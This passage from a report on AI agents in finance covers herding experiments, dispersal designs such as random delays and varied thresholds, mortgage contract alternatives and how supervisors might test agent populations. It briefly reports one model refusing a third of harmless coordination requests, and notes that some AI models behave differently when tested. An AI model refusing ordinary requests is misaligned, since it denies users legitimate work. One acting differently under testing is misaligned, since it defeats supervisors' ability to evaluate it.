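Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. Suppose 60 percent of the agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent chooses that opinion about 60 percent of the time, and the split stays roughly the same. If β is 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's behavior, the agent chooses it 82 percent of the time, and the majority quickly grows.

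For most models, the majority force weakened as groups got larger. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. Llama 3 70B could do so in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still reach agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

The agents were imitating each other rather than acting in lockstep, because each saw what all the others had chosen. The result fits with the finding that language models herd less than people. In the trading experiments, the models had their own information and mostly used it. In this experiment they had no reward, no memory of earlier rounds and no right answer, so they had only the majority to go on.

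### How far the results apply to household agents

None of these experiments tested agents on a decision like refinancing, though some came closer than others. A homeowner's agent sees a public mortgage rate and can decide whether to refinance without guessing what other agents will do. The trading panel and the fund game suggest that agents will mostly agree in that situation.

Even when models disagree, their decisions might not differ by much. Suppose one agent assumes that the family in the earlier example has a 5 percent chance of moving each year, and another assumes 20 percent. With refinancing costs of $6,000, the first agent would act under the square-root rule after rates drop 1.07 percentage points, and the second after they drop 1.29. Differences between borrowers' existing rates, which span several points, would spread out their refinancing far more.

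Shared errors are a more serious concern. Models trained on popular refinancing advice, which generally leaves out the value of waiting, could all use the break-even test and refinance their clients' mortgages too early. The clients would lose money, and investors would face more frequent waves of prepayment. The quiz results make such a shared mistake plausible, but they do not show that current models would make it.

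The experiment with false commentary is more relevant to investing than to refinancing. A homeowner can't refinance without an actual offer from a lender, so a real quote would soon show that a story about interest rates was false. An agent managing a stock portfolio has no such check on what a company is worth.

The fund game most resembles deciding whether to leave a weak bank. Companies with large uninsured balances have to guess what other depositors will do. Depending on the information they get, their agents might split between leaving and staying, or all follow the same cutoff.

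The games about scarce resources apply to lenders' limited capacity in a refinancing wave. If a million applications arrive in a month when lenders can handle 250,000, they have room for a quarter, well inside the range where Johnson's more sophisticated agents did badly. But lenders put late applicants in a queue instead of turning everyone away, and an agent can ask how long the wait will be. The comparison between one agent and many applies better to a family sharing a budget than to millions of strangers, because no single agent sees every homeowner's finances and the clients of different companies have not agreed to share an agent.

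Homeowners' agents normally can't see one another's decisions, so they have no majority to copy. An app could change this by telling its agents how many other users refinanced that week. The crypto trading record suggests that a company could also make its agents alike in subtler ways, such as by having its assistant always list the same three lenders first. Those three could then get most of the applications, whatever model the agents use.

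## Designing agents that do not all act at once

Dispersal means any design that makes similar agents act at different times, at different thresholds or on different options, such as applying to different lenders. Identical agents can't disperse on their own, because they have no way to decide which of them should do what.

### Why identical agents can't divide themselves

Suppose two homeowners have identical agents, and two equally good lenders can each take one new client today. The agents should pick different lenders, but if their software always gives the same answer to the same question, they will pick the same one. Making the agents more intelligent wouldn't help, because both would find the same reasons for choosing a lender.

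Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, which helps a little. If two agents each have an even chance of choosing either of two lenders, they choose different ones half of the time, and no other shared probability does better. To choose different lenders every time, they need something that differs between them, such as a number, a place in a list or an instruction from someone who can see both agents.

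In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this with agents that each had to complete a job on one of two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents had one round left before the deadline. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. Server A had been down, and an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable, but every agent also saw a record of a job that had just succeeded there.

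If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is:

Completed jobs = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete all eight possible jobs. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so B was idle and about six jobs got done. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the fifth model, tended to choose B, the smaller server, and completed only 4.88 jobs on average.

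The agents were right to believe the news about A. If each had instead chosen A with a probability of 74 percent, they would have completed 7.40 jobs on average, the most that nine agents choosing independently with the same probability can achieve. They would still have completed all eight only about 54 percent of the time, because too many agents would often have chosen the same server by chance.

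Giving the agents more shared information did not solve the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all chose A even after the researchers told them that nine agents were competing. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents choosing a route received a warning about what other drivers might do, but they all reacted the same way and the congestion continued. In another test, with both servers working, 16 agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 went to A, the ten it rejected all went to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. The jobs finished sooner when the agents couldn't see these counts.

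### A different number for each agent

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, without saying how to use it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
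| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative because the researchers used the same numbers in both and changed only the grouping. Sol agents' overall preference hardly changed, with 160 of 216 requests going to A when they shared a number and 158 when they didn't. But Sol tended to choose B when its number was high, so when a whole group shared a high number, most of the group went to B, which could complete only two jobs. When the numbers differed, a few agents in each group went to B and the rest went to A.

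Haiku ignored the numbers completely, but it followed an explicit rule. When the researchers told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Haiku and Sol obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. A looser rule, which left agents with higher numbers free to choose, made Luna perform worse. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the requests that contained a number.

Because reactions vary this much, it would be safer for ordinary software to draw the number and assign the option before the language model is called. A coordinator that could see every job would do even better, since it could send exactly seven agents to A and two to B.

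Crowding also did no lasting harm when agents had a second round before the deadline, because those that A had rejected tried again and every job got done. Refinancing is more like this version of the test, because an applicant at a busy lender usually has to wait but doesn't lose the chance to refinance. A bank run is more like the version with one round left.

### Spreading out automatic selling

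The server experiment tested agents choosing between options. In Kohli's simulated stock market, the problem was many agents selling at the same time. Automatic triggers caused most of the market-wide selling, and shared opinions caused little of it. Kohli also tested ways to prevent this selling.

The simulated market has 20 large American stocks. The simulation draws their underlying returns at random, in blocks of about 20 days, from real trading days between 1990 and 2022. In the standard version, AI agents manage 5 percent of the market. An agent's opinion of a stock combines a part that all models share, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to its client, plus a tendency to expect recent trends to continue. Agents act on new opinions when their clients talk to them, and clients talk to them more often after a large market move.

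Many agents also follow a risk rule, which they check every day. The volatility rule is:

Share of planned holdings to keep = target volatility / recent volatility, up to a maximum of 1

A client who normally has 60 percent in stocks gets a volatility target of 12 percent a year. If the portfolio's recent volatility rises to 24 percent, the agent sells half of the client's stocks. Agents with the loss rule sell half of the client's holdings after a loss of 15 percent from the peak, and buy them back once the loss has shrunk to 7.5 percent.

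The agents trade at once, and their effect on prices grows with the square root of the amount they have recently sold, so four times as much selling pushes prices down twice as far. Kohli found that in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, the agents' own trades pushed the market down 0.62 percent when they managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent.

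The next table shows how several changes affected this worst-case fall. The last column shows the effect on clients' yearly returns, in basis points, after trading costs and an allowance for risk.

| Change | Worst-case fall | Clients' returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% | +3 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% | −226 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +40 |
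| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% | −2 |
| Limit on agents' total trading | −35% | 0 |
| Slower trades, different settings and the limit together | −63% | +36 |

The limit takes effect when the agents' combined trades exceed 20 percent of a normal day's volume, and then holds them to 10 percent. On its own, it restricted trading on about one day in seven, but with the other two changes in place, it did so on fewer than one day in a hundred.

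Random noise made matters worse because agents kept trading on meaningless changes of opinion, at their clients' expense. It also left the agents' risk rules unchanged. Dispersal can help only if it acts on whatever makes the agents trade together.

The best remedy depended on the type of rule. When every agent followed the volatility rule, giving them different settings reduced the worst-case fall by 65 percent, while slower trading reduced it by 19 percent. All the agents saw the same rise in volatility, so slowing their trades did not change the signal. When every agent followed the loss rule, slower trading reduced the fall by 34 percent, while different settings had no clear effect. Clients already reached the loss limit at different times because they held different amounts of stock. Slower selling reduced the losses that would have triggered further sales.

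Under 14 other sets of assumptions, Kohli found reductions between 59 and 70 percent, fairly close to the original 63 percent. The effect on clients was less certain, ranging from a loss of 103 basis points a year to a gain of 273, and none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. The evidence supports Kohli's conclusion that clients bore no measurable cost, but it does not show that they would be better off.

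Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market, and found them dangerous mainly in fast crashes. They deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points with the three changes in place. In 2008, prices fell slowly enough for agents to sell early and buy back before the bottom, which made the final fall slightly smaller.

### When more providers help

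Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones had no effect on worst-case selling, because it changed the agents' opinions but not their risk rules. The volatility rule uses the same market data whichever company supplies the model.

Using a variety of providers does help when only one fails, as in the earlier test with false information. The harm grew with the failed provider's share of the agents, and the market fell by 0.67 percent when that share was 40 percent. When Kohli sent the false information to every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of the number of providers. The three changes to trading roughly halved that fall without correcting the information.

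These results come from simple programs whose opinions Kohli made as similar to one another as those of real language models. The market contains no bonds, so it provides little evidence about mortgage hedging. It also has no traders who try to trade ahead of the agents, which matters for the remedy of spreading trades over five days, because a fixed schedule would create a backlog of expected sales every time, like the one that other traders sold ahead of in 1987. Unpredictable timing would give such traders less to exploit, as Harvey and colleagues found for pension funds.

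### Measuring lockstep without seeing anyone's trades

A supervisor can't tell how dangerous a group of agents is by looking at one company's clients. Kohli proposes a fragility index that uses only the agents' combined trades and public prices:

Fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √F / (1 − κ)

Here F is the day-to-day standard deviation of the agents' combined net trades, as a share of normal trading volume. σ is the market's daily volatility, Y is how strongly trades move prices, and κ is the loop gain. If F quadruples, the index doubles. A loop gain of 0.2 would raise the index by a quarter.

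To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 widely varying markets and used the first half of each market's history to predict worst-case selling in the second half. In markets held back for testing, the index explained 56 percent of the variation, and the share of the market that agents managed explained 23 percent. The concentration of providers explained none, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about this danger by counting providers.

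The predictions were still rough, missing by 39 basis points on average when the typical worst-case fall was 87. Leaving out the loop gain made no difference, because the loop was weak in most of these markets. The same model produced the index and all 240 markets, so the index would need recalibrating before anyone could use it on a real market.

Companies would not have to reveal their clients' trades to produce these figures. Each company could first put its clients' trades on a common scale, so that each client's daily trade averages zero and has a variance of 1. Let S be the sum of these scaled trades across all N clients on one day. By the earlier formula for correlated agents, the average value of S² is N + N(N−1)ρ, so:

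Effective number of independent decision-makers = N² / (average of S²)

If a million clients trade independently, S is typically about 1,000 and the formula gives a million. If S is typically about 700,000, the million clients are equivalent to about two independent clients.

Companies can combine their totals with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the overall sum. They can also add random noise so that nobody can work out what one client did. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tested, the noise changed the estimate by only about 0.2 percent, but it triggered the daily trading limit on an extra 23 days in every hundred. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference.

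A high correlation is a warning that agents are trading together, but a supervisor would still have to find out whether it reflects a harmful rush or a sensible response to good information.

### A ten-minute delay for car chargers

Britain already requires dispersal for electric vehicle chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, new home and workplace chargers generally come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. This moves demand to quieter hours, but it can also lead many chargers to start at the same moment, such as when a cheap overnight rate begins.

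The regulations therefore require a random delay of up to 600 seconds. The charger draws a new delay, to the nearest second, whenever it is about to start charging or change its charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. Owners can cancel each delay. The delay doesn't apply if an equivalent one has already taken place or the charger is responding to certain requests to help balance the grid.

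If a million chargers each draw 7 kilowatts, switching them all on at once adds 7 gigawatts of demand. Spreading the starts evenly over ten minutes still adds 7 gigawatts in total, but demand rises by only about 12 megawatts per second, which gives power stations and batteries time to respond.

The delay costs drivers very little. The average wait is five minutes, during which a 7-kilowatt charger would have supplied about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. If the cheap rate is 20 pence per kilowatt-hour below the normal one, a driver who needs the entire cheap period loses about 12 pence, while anyone whose car is full before the period ends loses nothing. The charger maker Pod Energy tells customers they may lose a few minutes of the lower rate and explains how to override the delay.

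Some companies interpreted the right to override as letting users switch off the delay permanently, which the government had not intended, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's consultation, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025). The department proposed new rules that would limit each override to one charging session, extend the delay to heat pumps and home batteries, and replace the 2021 regulations. Its later document on licensing, also titled *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), gives December 31, 2027 as the start date for the new requirements on heating appliances and batteries.

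BEAMA, the manufacturers' trade association, has asked the government to minimize the random delay. TÜV SÜD's *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance with The Electric Vehicles* (2025), which Britain's product-safety regulator commissioned, lists the delay among the challenges for testers. Someone who sees a charger start after four minutes can't tell from one trial whether the delay was random.

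### What a random wait would cost a homeowner

Households would pay more if their agents delayed refinancing. If each agent waited a random 0 to 30 days, the average household would lose 15 days of savings, or about $147, based on the $3,583 a year that Morgan Stanley expects a household to save.

Mortgage rates could also move during the wait. With the volatility that Agarwal and colleagues assume, a typical move over 15 days is about 0.22 percentage points. On a $300,000 loan at 6.5 percent, a move of that size changes the monthly payment by about $44. Rates are as likely to fall as to rise, and an agent can postpone refinancing if they rise. But a client who misses a low rate that doesn't return for years could lose far more than $147.

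The delay would do little to steady the bond market, because hedgers trade on expected refinancing. In the earlier example, the expected life of a loan fell from 100 months to 50. An average wait of half a month would make that 50.5 months, and hedgers would still buy almost as many bonds. A random delay works for chargers because the grid needs only a few minutes to adjust.

Giving agents different thresholds would address this more directly. Suppose a million households have 5.5 percent loans and all their agents wait for a drop of 1.30 points, the best threshold for the loan in the earlier example. They all refinance when the market rate reaches 4.2 percent. If their thresholds are instead spread evenly from 1.05 to 1.55 points, about 200,000 households refinance with each tenth of a point the rate falls from 4.45 to 3.95 percent. Expected refinancing then changes more gradually with rates,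 so hedgers adjust their positions less after each small move.

Giving clients different thresholds also costs less than waiting. In the model behind Agarwal and colleagues' exact rule, moving the threshold by a tenth of a point costs the borrower about $40 in today's money, counting all future refinancing. Clients at the ends of the range would lose between $220 and $320, and the average client about $90. Small changes cost little because a borrower who refinances slightly early starts saving sooner, which nearly offsets the lost option value. Using different settings for risk rules also cost little in Kohli's simulation, and it reduced worst-case selling more than any other single change in the table.

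The benefit would be small when borrowers already have loans at many different rates, as they do now. It would be greatest after a sudden fall in rates left many borrowers with nearly identical loans.

### Why clients would opt out

Even a cheap form of dispersal is hard to maintain if clients can choose whether to take part. Suppose a million clients all accept the random wait, which costs each of them $147, and the steadier market saves each of them $200. Everyone comes out $53 ahead. But one client's wait contributes only a millionth of that benefit, so it saves that client about two hundredths of a cent. Whatever the others do, each client is better off with an agent that doesn't wait.

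The temptation to skip the delay is greater when lenders are busy. Suppose a million households apply at random times over one month, and lenders can process 250,000 applications a month. The average household gets its new loan two months after the rate falls, counting both the random wait and the queue. A household whose agent applies on the first day gets its loan almost immediately and saves about $600 more than the average household. A company that advertised instant applications would attract clients, and its competitors would have to drop their delays too.

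A dominant provider would have more reason to disperse its clients. If the $200 benefit is proportional to the number of clients who wait, a company that serves 80 percent of them can give each one $160 for a cost of $147. A company that serves 10 percent can give each client only $20. Voluntary dispersal is therefore easier to organize when there are few providers, although the failure of one model is then more damaging. But even the dominant company could lose clients to a rival that acts immediately, since those clients would keep nearly all of the benefit without waiting.

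This problem remains even though Kohli found that dispersal had no measurable cost. The simulation compared markets in which every agent changed its behavior with markets in which none did. If all the other agents spread their sales over five days, an agent that sold everything on the first day would probably get a better price, because most of the selling would still be to come. The incentive to go first is even stronger in a bank run.

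Agents have a reason to spread out on their own when crowding hurts those in the crowd. In the server experiment, an agent that chose A along with everyone else had a six-in-nine chance of completing its job, while an agent that switched to B was certain to succeed. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that if agents knew the capacities and the number of competitors, and each acted only in its own interest, each would choose A 81 percent of the time. Together they would complete 7.29 jobs, close to the 7.40 possible if they aimed for the best joint result. These agents need a way to make different choices, but no one has to make them use it.

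### Whether a loyal agent may wait

An agent's duty of loyalty is its legal obligation to act for the principal's benefit. Broadly, the agent may not put its own interests or those of outsiders ahead of the principal's without informed consent. It is less clear when a company that supplies a personal AI agent owes this duty. That may depend on the contract and on whether the law treats the service as financial advice.

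Some ways of spreading out agents' actions don't conflict with clients' interests. If two lenders make equally good offers, an agent can choose between them at random without costing its client anything. A company that can't submit a million applications at the same moment needs some way to order them, and a random order is fair to clients who all want to go first.

A deliberate wait is different, because the client loses money so that others can benefit. It would be hard to call an agent loyal if it hid the wait, even if the loss was small. The wait would be easier to defend if the agent explained it, gave its expected cost and let the client refuse. Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, similarly argues that openness about how delays and overrides work in smart appliances is critical to keeping people's trust. The company would also have to show that its draws were random. Otherwise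 it could let favored clients go first, or slow everyone down and then charge for faster service.

Kohli notes that risk rules that protect each client can be dangerous when many clients have them, and argues that varying the rules' settings preserves the protection because every client still has a limit. That seems right as long as each setting suits the client. A cautious retiree, for example, should not be given a loose limit just to add variety to the market.

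Asking an agent to wait would be much harder to justify during a bank run than in ordinary refinancing. A company with uninsured deposits could lose much of its money, and it is unlikely to accept that risk for the sake of other depositors. In ordinary refinancing, many clients might accept a small cost if it were well explained. Their right to refuse keeps the agent loyal to them, but it also means the arrangement could fail if enough of them refuse. A legal requirement that covered every agent would ease both problems, because obeying the law is not disloyal and no provider could win clients by offering to skip the wait.

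## Changing the market and supervising the agent population

Random waits and varied thresholds work only if clients accept them or the law requires them. A government could instead weaken the hedging loop without changing the agents. Different mortgage contracts could make mortgage duration change less when rates move, and limits on large hedgers could reduce the hedging. A central bank that stood ready to trade could soften the effect of hedging on rates.

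### Four other mortgage contracts

The table compares four alternatives to the standard American loan.

| Contract | What changes for the borrower | Likely effect on the loop | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment penalty | Pays a fee to repay early | Weaker while the fee applies | Borrowers who refinance or move early |
| Adjustable rate | Rate follows the market every one to five years | Much weaker | Households, when rates rise |
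| Danish loan | May also repay at the loan's market price | Weaker when rates rise, perhaps stronger when they fall | New borrowers, through a slightly higher rate |
| Automatic reset | Rate falls with the market but never rises | Stronger near record lows | New borrowers, through a much higher starting rate |

All four would apply only to new loans, so it would take years for any of them to change the market as a whole.

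#### Prepayment penalties

A prepayment penalty makes borrowers respond less to a fall in rates, while agents would make them respond more strongly. In the model in *Negative Convexity in Pass-Through MBS* (2026), a security with a prepayment option is negatively convex only if borrowers respond strongly to lower rates and rates are low enough for them to act.

Under the exact rule of Agarwal and colleagues, if an agent cuts the cost of refinancing a $300,000 loan to $1,500, its client should refinance once rates drop by 0.61 percentage points. A 2 percent penalty adds $6,000 to the cost and raises the threshold to 1.47 points. The threshold is 1.30 points for a borrower who pays $6,000 in fees and no penalty, so a modest penalty could more than offset the agent's savings on paperwork.

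The calculation treats the penalty as permanent, but federal rules allow American lenders to charge at most 2 percent in the first two years and 1 percent in the third, and only on some fixed-rate loans. An agent whose client's penalty expires next month would wait. If a million households borrowed in the same month and rates then fell, their agents would all apply at once when the penalties expired.

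German lenders go further and generally charge borrowers who repay during the fixed-rate period for the lost interest, although borrowers can repay without this charge after ten years. A loan with full compensation behaves much like an ordinary bond, so investors have little prepayment risk to hedge, but the household gains almost nothing when rates fall.

Penalties help borrowers who rarely refinance, because they let lenders offer a lower starting rate. Abel suggests that American lenders still seldom use them because the standard loan lets lenders charge more over time to people who don't shop around for a mortgage. These people also tend not to refinance, so lenders don't have to identify them in advance. In Abel's model, penalties reduce this extra profit and automatic refinancing reduces it further. Abel proposes a tax on refinancing instead. It would discourage fast borrowers from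 refinancing and lower the starting rate for everyone, and a large enough tax might lead lenders to offer loans that refinance automatically.

#### Adjustable rates

Borrowers with adjustable rates have little reason to refinance when market rates fall, because their own rates soon follow. The duration of these loans also stays short. If a rate is fixed for three years, the loan's duration can't rise much above 3, whereas the duration of the MBS in the earlier example went from 2.4 to 7.8.

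The household takes on the risk that investors no longer bear. If the rate on a new $300,000 loan soon resets from 4 percent to 7 percent, the monthly payment rises 39 percent, from about $1,432 to about $1,996. Elenev and Liu (2025), in *Mortgage Structure, Financial Stability, and Risk Sharing*, report that when central banks in the major economies raised rates by about 4 to 5 percentage points in 2022 and 2023, mortgage payments rose 15 to 25 percent in countries where adjustable rates are common and hardly changed in the United States.

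When rates rise, banks with fixed-rate loans pay more for deposits but earn the same interest. Adjustable-rate loans earn them more, but more borrowers default. Elenev and Liu modeled both effects and found that banks' net worth was steadiest when mortgage rates were fixed for about three years. Borrowers and savers shared interest-rate risk best at about five years. The model has no bond investors who hedge prepayment, so its support for a shorter fixed period doesn't depend on the hedging loop.

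Lenders could also reduce the risk to households. *Structuring Mortgages for Macroeconomic Stability* (Campbell, Clara and Cocco, 2021) studies an adjustable-rate mortgage that lets borrowers pay only the interest during a recession and take longer to repay. At 7 percent, this would cut the payment in the example from $1,996 to $1,750. In the paper's model, the option kept household spending steadier over the business cycle and shifted defaults to periods of growth.

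Agents could still act together when introductory rates expire. In Britain and Australia, many loans start with a low rate for a set time, and attentive borrowers switch when it ends. But the expiry dates depend on when people borrowed, so lenders know them in advance, and a sudden fall in rates doesn't bring them all forward.

#### Danish loans

*Peas in a Pod* (Berg, Nielsen and Vickery, 2018) explains how the Danish mortgage system works. A mortgage bank funds each loan by selling bonds with matching payments. The bank keeps the risk of default, and the bondholders take the risks of changing interest rates and early repayment. When rates fall, borrowers can repay at face value, as Americans can. When rates rise, they can also cancel the debt by buying back the bonds behind their loan at the market price.

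Suppose a household borrows $300,000 at 3 percent and rates soon rise to 6 percent. The remaining payments are then worth about $211,000. A Danish household could take out a new $211,000 loan at 6 percent and use it to buy back the old one. The monthly payment would stay at about $1,265, but the debt would shrink by about $89,000.

An American household would have to repay the full $300,000, so many people with low-rate loans put off moving, which economists call lock-in. Fonseca, Liu and Mabille (2026), in *Unlocking Mortgage Lock-In*, estimate that lock-in after a temporary rise in rates reduces mortgage borrowers' moves by 25 percent. The Danish option would largely remove the problem. Alex Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *A Danish Fix for U.S. Mortgage Lock-in* (2026) cites a model in which it would raise American mortgage rates by only 18 basis points on average, or about $36 a month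 on a $300,000 loan at 6.5 percent.

Danish homeowners used the option to buy back 243 billion kroner of bonds when refinancing in 2022, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Homeowners refinanced loans for DKK 243 billion in 2022* (2023). The central bank's *Refinancing behaviour by homeowners in Denmark when mortgage rates rise* reports that borrowers refinanced one in five fixed-rate mortgages this way in the first three quarters of that year, at a typical discount of 18 percent. Borrowers used 62 percent of the discount to reduce their debt and took the rest in cash.

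These purchases counteract the hedging loop, because homeowners buy long-term bonds when hedgers are selling them. Berg and colleagues describe homeowners as possible "buyers of last resort" if bond prices fall too far. The new loans also have rates close to the market rate, so they have a shorter duration than the old ones and leave investors with less to hedge.

The loop still exists in Denmark. *Domestic bond portfolio adjustments during duration jumps* (Achord, Autrup and colleagues, 2021) found that the duration of Danish mortgage bonds had jumped at least once a year since 2015. In a typical episode, mortgage-bond yields rose by 20 to 40 basis points within a month or two. Danish government yields also rose relative to German ones, with no clear economic cause. Pension companies, insurers and investment funds, which together own about half of these bonds, bought more of them than usual,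 which limited the damage. But the researchers had no data on derivatives, which pension companies probably use for much of their hedging, so some of these buyers may have been selling duration through them at the same time.

When rates fall, the Danish option does not weaken the loop. The average duration of callable Danish mortgage bonds fell by 1.8 years in March 2019, to 3.1 years, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Large decline in mortgage bond duration* (2019).

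AI agents could make this side of the loop worse. A household that swaps a 3 percent loan for a 6 percent one has a loan worth refinancing if rates fall again. An agent could buy back the old loan after each large rise and refinance after each large fall. Half of American borrowers now pay less than 4 percent, which keeps them out of the next refinancing wave. If they had Danish loans and agents that did this, many would have loans near the market rate, where negative convexity is greatest.

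#### Loans that reset automatically

A "ratchet" mortgage is much like the self-refinancing loan in Berger and colleagues' model, except that its rate follows a long-term government bond yield. It too would start at a higher rate than an ordinary fixed loan, according to Equitable Growth's *Shared responsibility mortgages*, and borrowers who are slow to refinance would gain the most.

This contract is probably the fairest of the four, but also the one that would worsen the feedback loop most. When market rates are at a new low, a further fall gains investors little because the mortgage rate drops too, while a rise leaves them with a loan that pays less than the market. The loan's duration would therefore change sharply around each new low.

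Automatic resets would also make borrowers more alike. Suppose three households borrow at 5, 6 and 7 percent, and the market rate then falls to 4.5 percent. With ordinary loans and a refinancing threshold of 1.3 points, the households at 6 and 7 percent refinance and the one at 5 percent keeps its loan. With automatic resets, all three end up at 4.5 percent, and their rates drop together whenever the market rate hits a new low. Differences in existing rates would no longer divide borrowers into groups.

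### Limits on large hedgers

When the government rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, it limited each company's mortgage portfolio to $850 billion at the end of 2009. The portfolios then had to shrink by 10 percent a year, later 15 percent, until they reached $250 billion. The limit has been $225 billion since the end of 2022, although the regulator kept a lower ceiling on agency MBS until January 2026.

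If both companies filled their limits, they would hold $450 billion of mortgages. If those mortgages were as convex as the market was in 2003 and the companies hedged all of them, Perli and Sack's estimate implies that a half-point move in rates would lead them to trade about $33 billion of ten-year bonds. At 12 basis points per $100 billion, that trading would move rates by another 4 basis points. The loop gain would be about 0.08, compared with 0.24 for 2003 by the same method. So even after the regulator's change, the limits prevent these two companies from recreating the 2003 loop on their own.

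But a limit on one owner's portfolio doesn't stop other owners from hedging. If hedge funds and REITs had bought the mortgages that went to the Federal Reserve after 2008, the loop might have been just as strong. Limits also reduce demand for MBS, which tends to raise mortgage rates, so a government that wants cheaper home loans has a reason to loosen the limits.

Regulators could instead require large hedgers to hold more capital, which would let them tolerate a wider duration gap and trade more slowly. Their shareholders would bear the cost, and borrowers would probably share it. Letting the companies hedge less without more capital would also weaken the feedback loop, but taxpayers might have to cover the losses.

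### Trading halts and promises to buy

American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. They close for the day if it reaches 20 percent. Exchanges introduced these market-wide halts after the 1987 crash and used them four times in March 2020. A pause gives people time to check whether bad news is true and buyers time to raise money, which could help if many agents sold on the same false report.

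The prospect of a halt can also make people rush to trade before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced limits that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt, much as Chilean savers had a reason to switch funds early. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that AI agents could learn to anticipate halts and get around them by trading in other markets.

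Trading halts would do little about a wave of mortgage hedging. In 2013, the ten-year yield rose 1.2 percentage points over about three months, an average of less than 2 basis points per trading day. Daily changes that small would not trigger any rule meant for a crash. And after any pause, hedgers would still have the same amount of duration to buy or sell.

Danielsson and Uthemann prefer that central banks commit to providing money automatically once prices fall by a set amount. Agents that know about the commitment have less reason to sell in expectation of a deeper fall. The public would bear some of the risk, and traders might borrow more because they expected help. In a sell-off like the one in 2026, a promise to buy bonds could also work against the central bank's efforts to control inflation.

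### What a supervisor would need to see

Testing one agent cannot show how a million of them behave together. In the earlier example, each agent refinanced just as often when the agents were perfectly correlated as when they were independent, but the typical swing in the total number of refinancings was a thousand times larger when they were correlated.

To tell these cases apart, a supervisor would need three kinds of information:

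- Total flows, meaning how many applications or trades all agents together would make at each level of rates or prices.
- Shared triggers, including thresholds, volatility rules and the default settings that most clients never change.
- Dependence on providers, including which models and data feeds the agents use and how quickly a client could switch.

Supervisors could learn some of this by testing whole populations of agents. For example, they could give 10,000 copies of an agent realistic clients with different loans, lower the mortgage rate by a tenth of a percentage point at a time, and count the refinancing applications at each step. Adding up the results for several companies would show whether refinancing rises gradually or jumps at one rate. A further test could let simulated hedgers respond to the applications, then give the agents the resulting mortgage rate.

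The Bank of England is working on something similar for trading. In *Agents of change* (2026), a June 30 speech, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank was running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features could cause agents to herd. The Bank has already run stress exercises in which financial firms learn of one another's actions and respond over several rounds. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest connecting supervisors' AI systems directly to those of private firms, which would allow many more rounds. Such tests are limited because some AI models behave differently when tested, a problem Breeden also raised.

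Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a registry in which financial institutions list the AI systems they use for critical work. This would show some of the cases where institutions depend on the same system, but it would miss a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Muse if the company behind it is not a financial institution. The registry would also need to record the systems' settings. Even then, a measure of the agents' combined trades, such as Kohli's fragility index, would probably give a better warning.

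Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, are more pessimistic about monitoring. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows mathematically that adding more agents cannot remove the risk from a fault in a model they all share. Monitoring can't remove that risk either if the resulting harm is irreversible and happens too fast for anyone to intercept, so the paper recommends limiting dependence on any one model beforehand. This argument fits a sudden transfer of deposits better than refinancing, because a mortgage application takes weeks, which leaves time to notice an error and stop it. The argument also concerns faults, so it doesn't cover agents that are all correct at the same time.

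### Warnings and rules in force

Officials have issued many warnings about AI agents that act alike, but the main rules in force were written for other problems.

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has pressed the Bank of England to do more about AI, accusing it of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected the charge in April 2026 and described its work on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In her June speech, Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

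Breeden raised several possible remedies. Developers could build public goals into agents' objectives, or authorities could adopt guardrails such as trading halts that would stop agents across a whole market. She announced no new rule, but said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this statement a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

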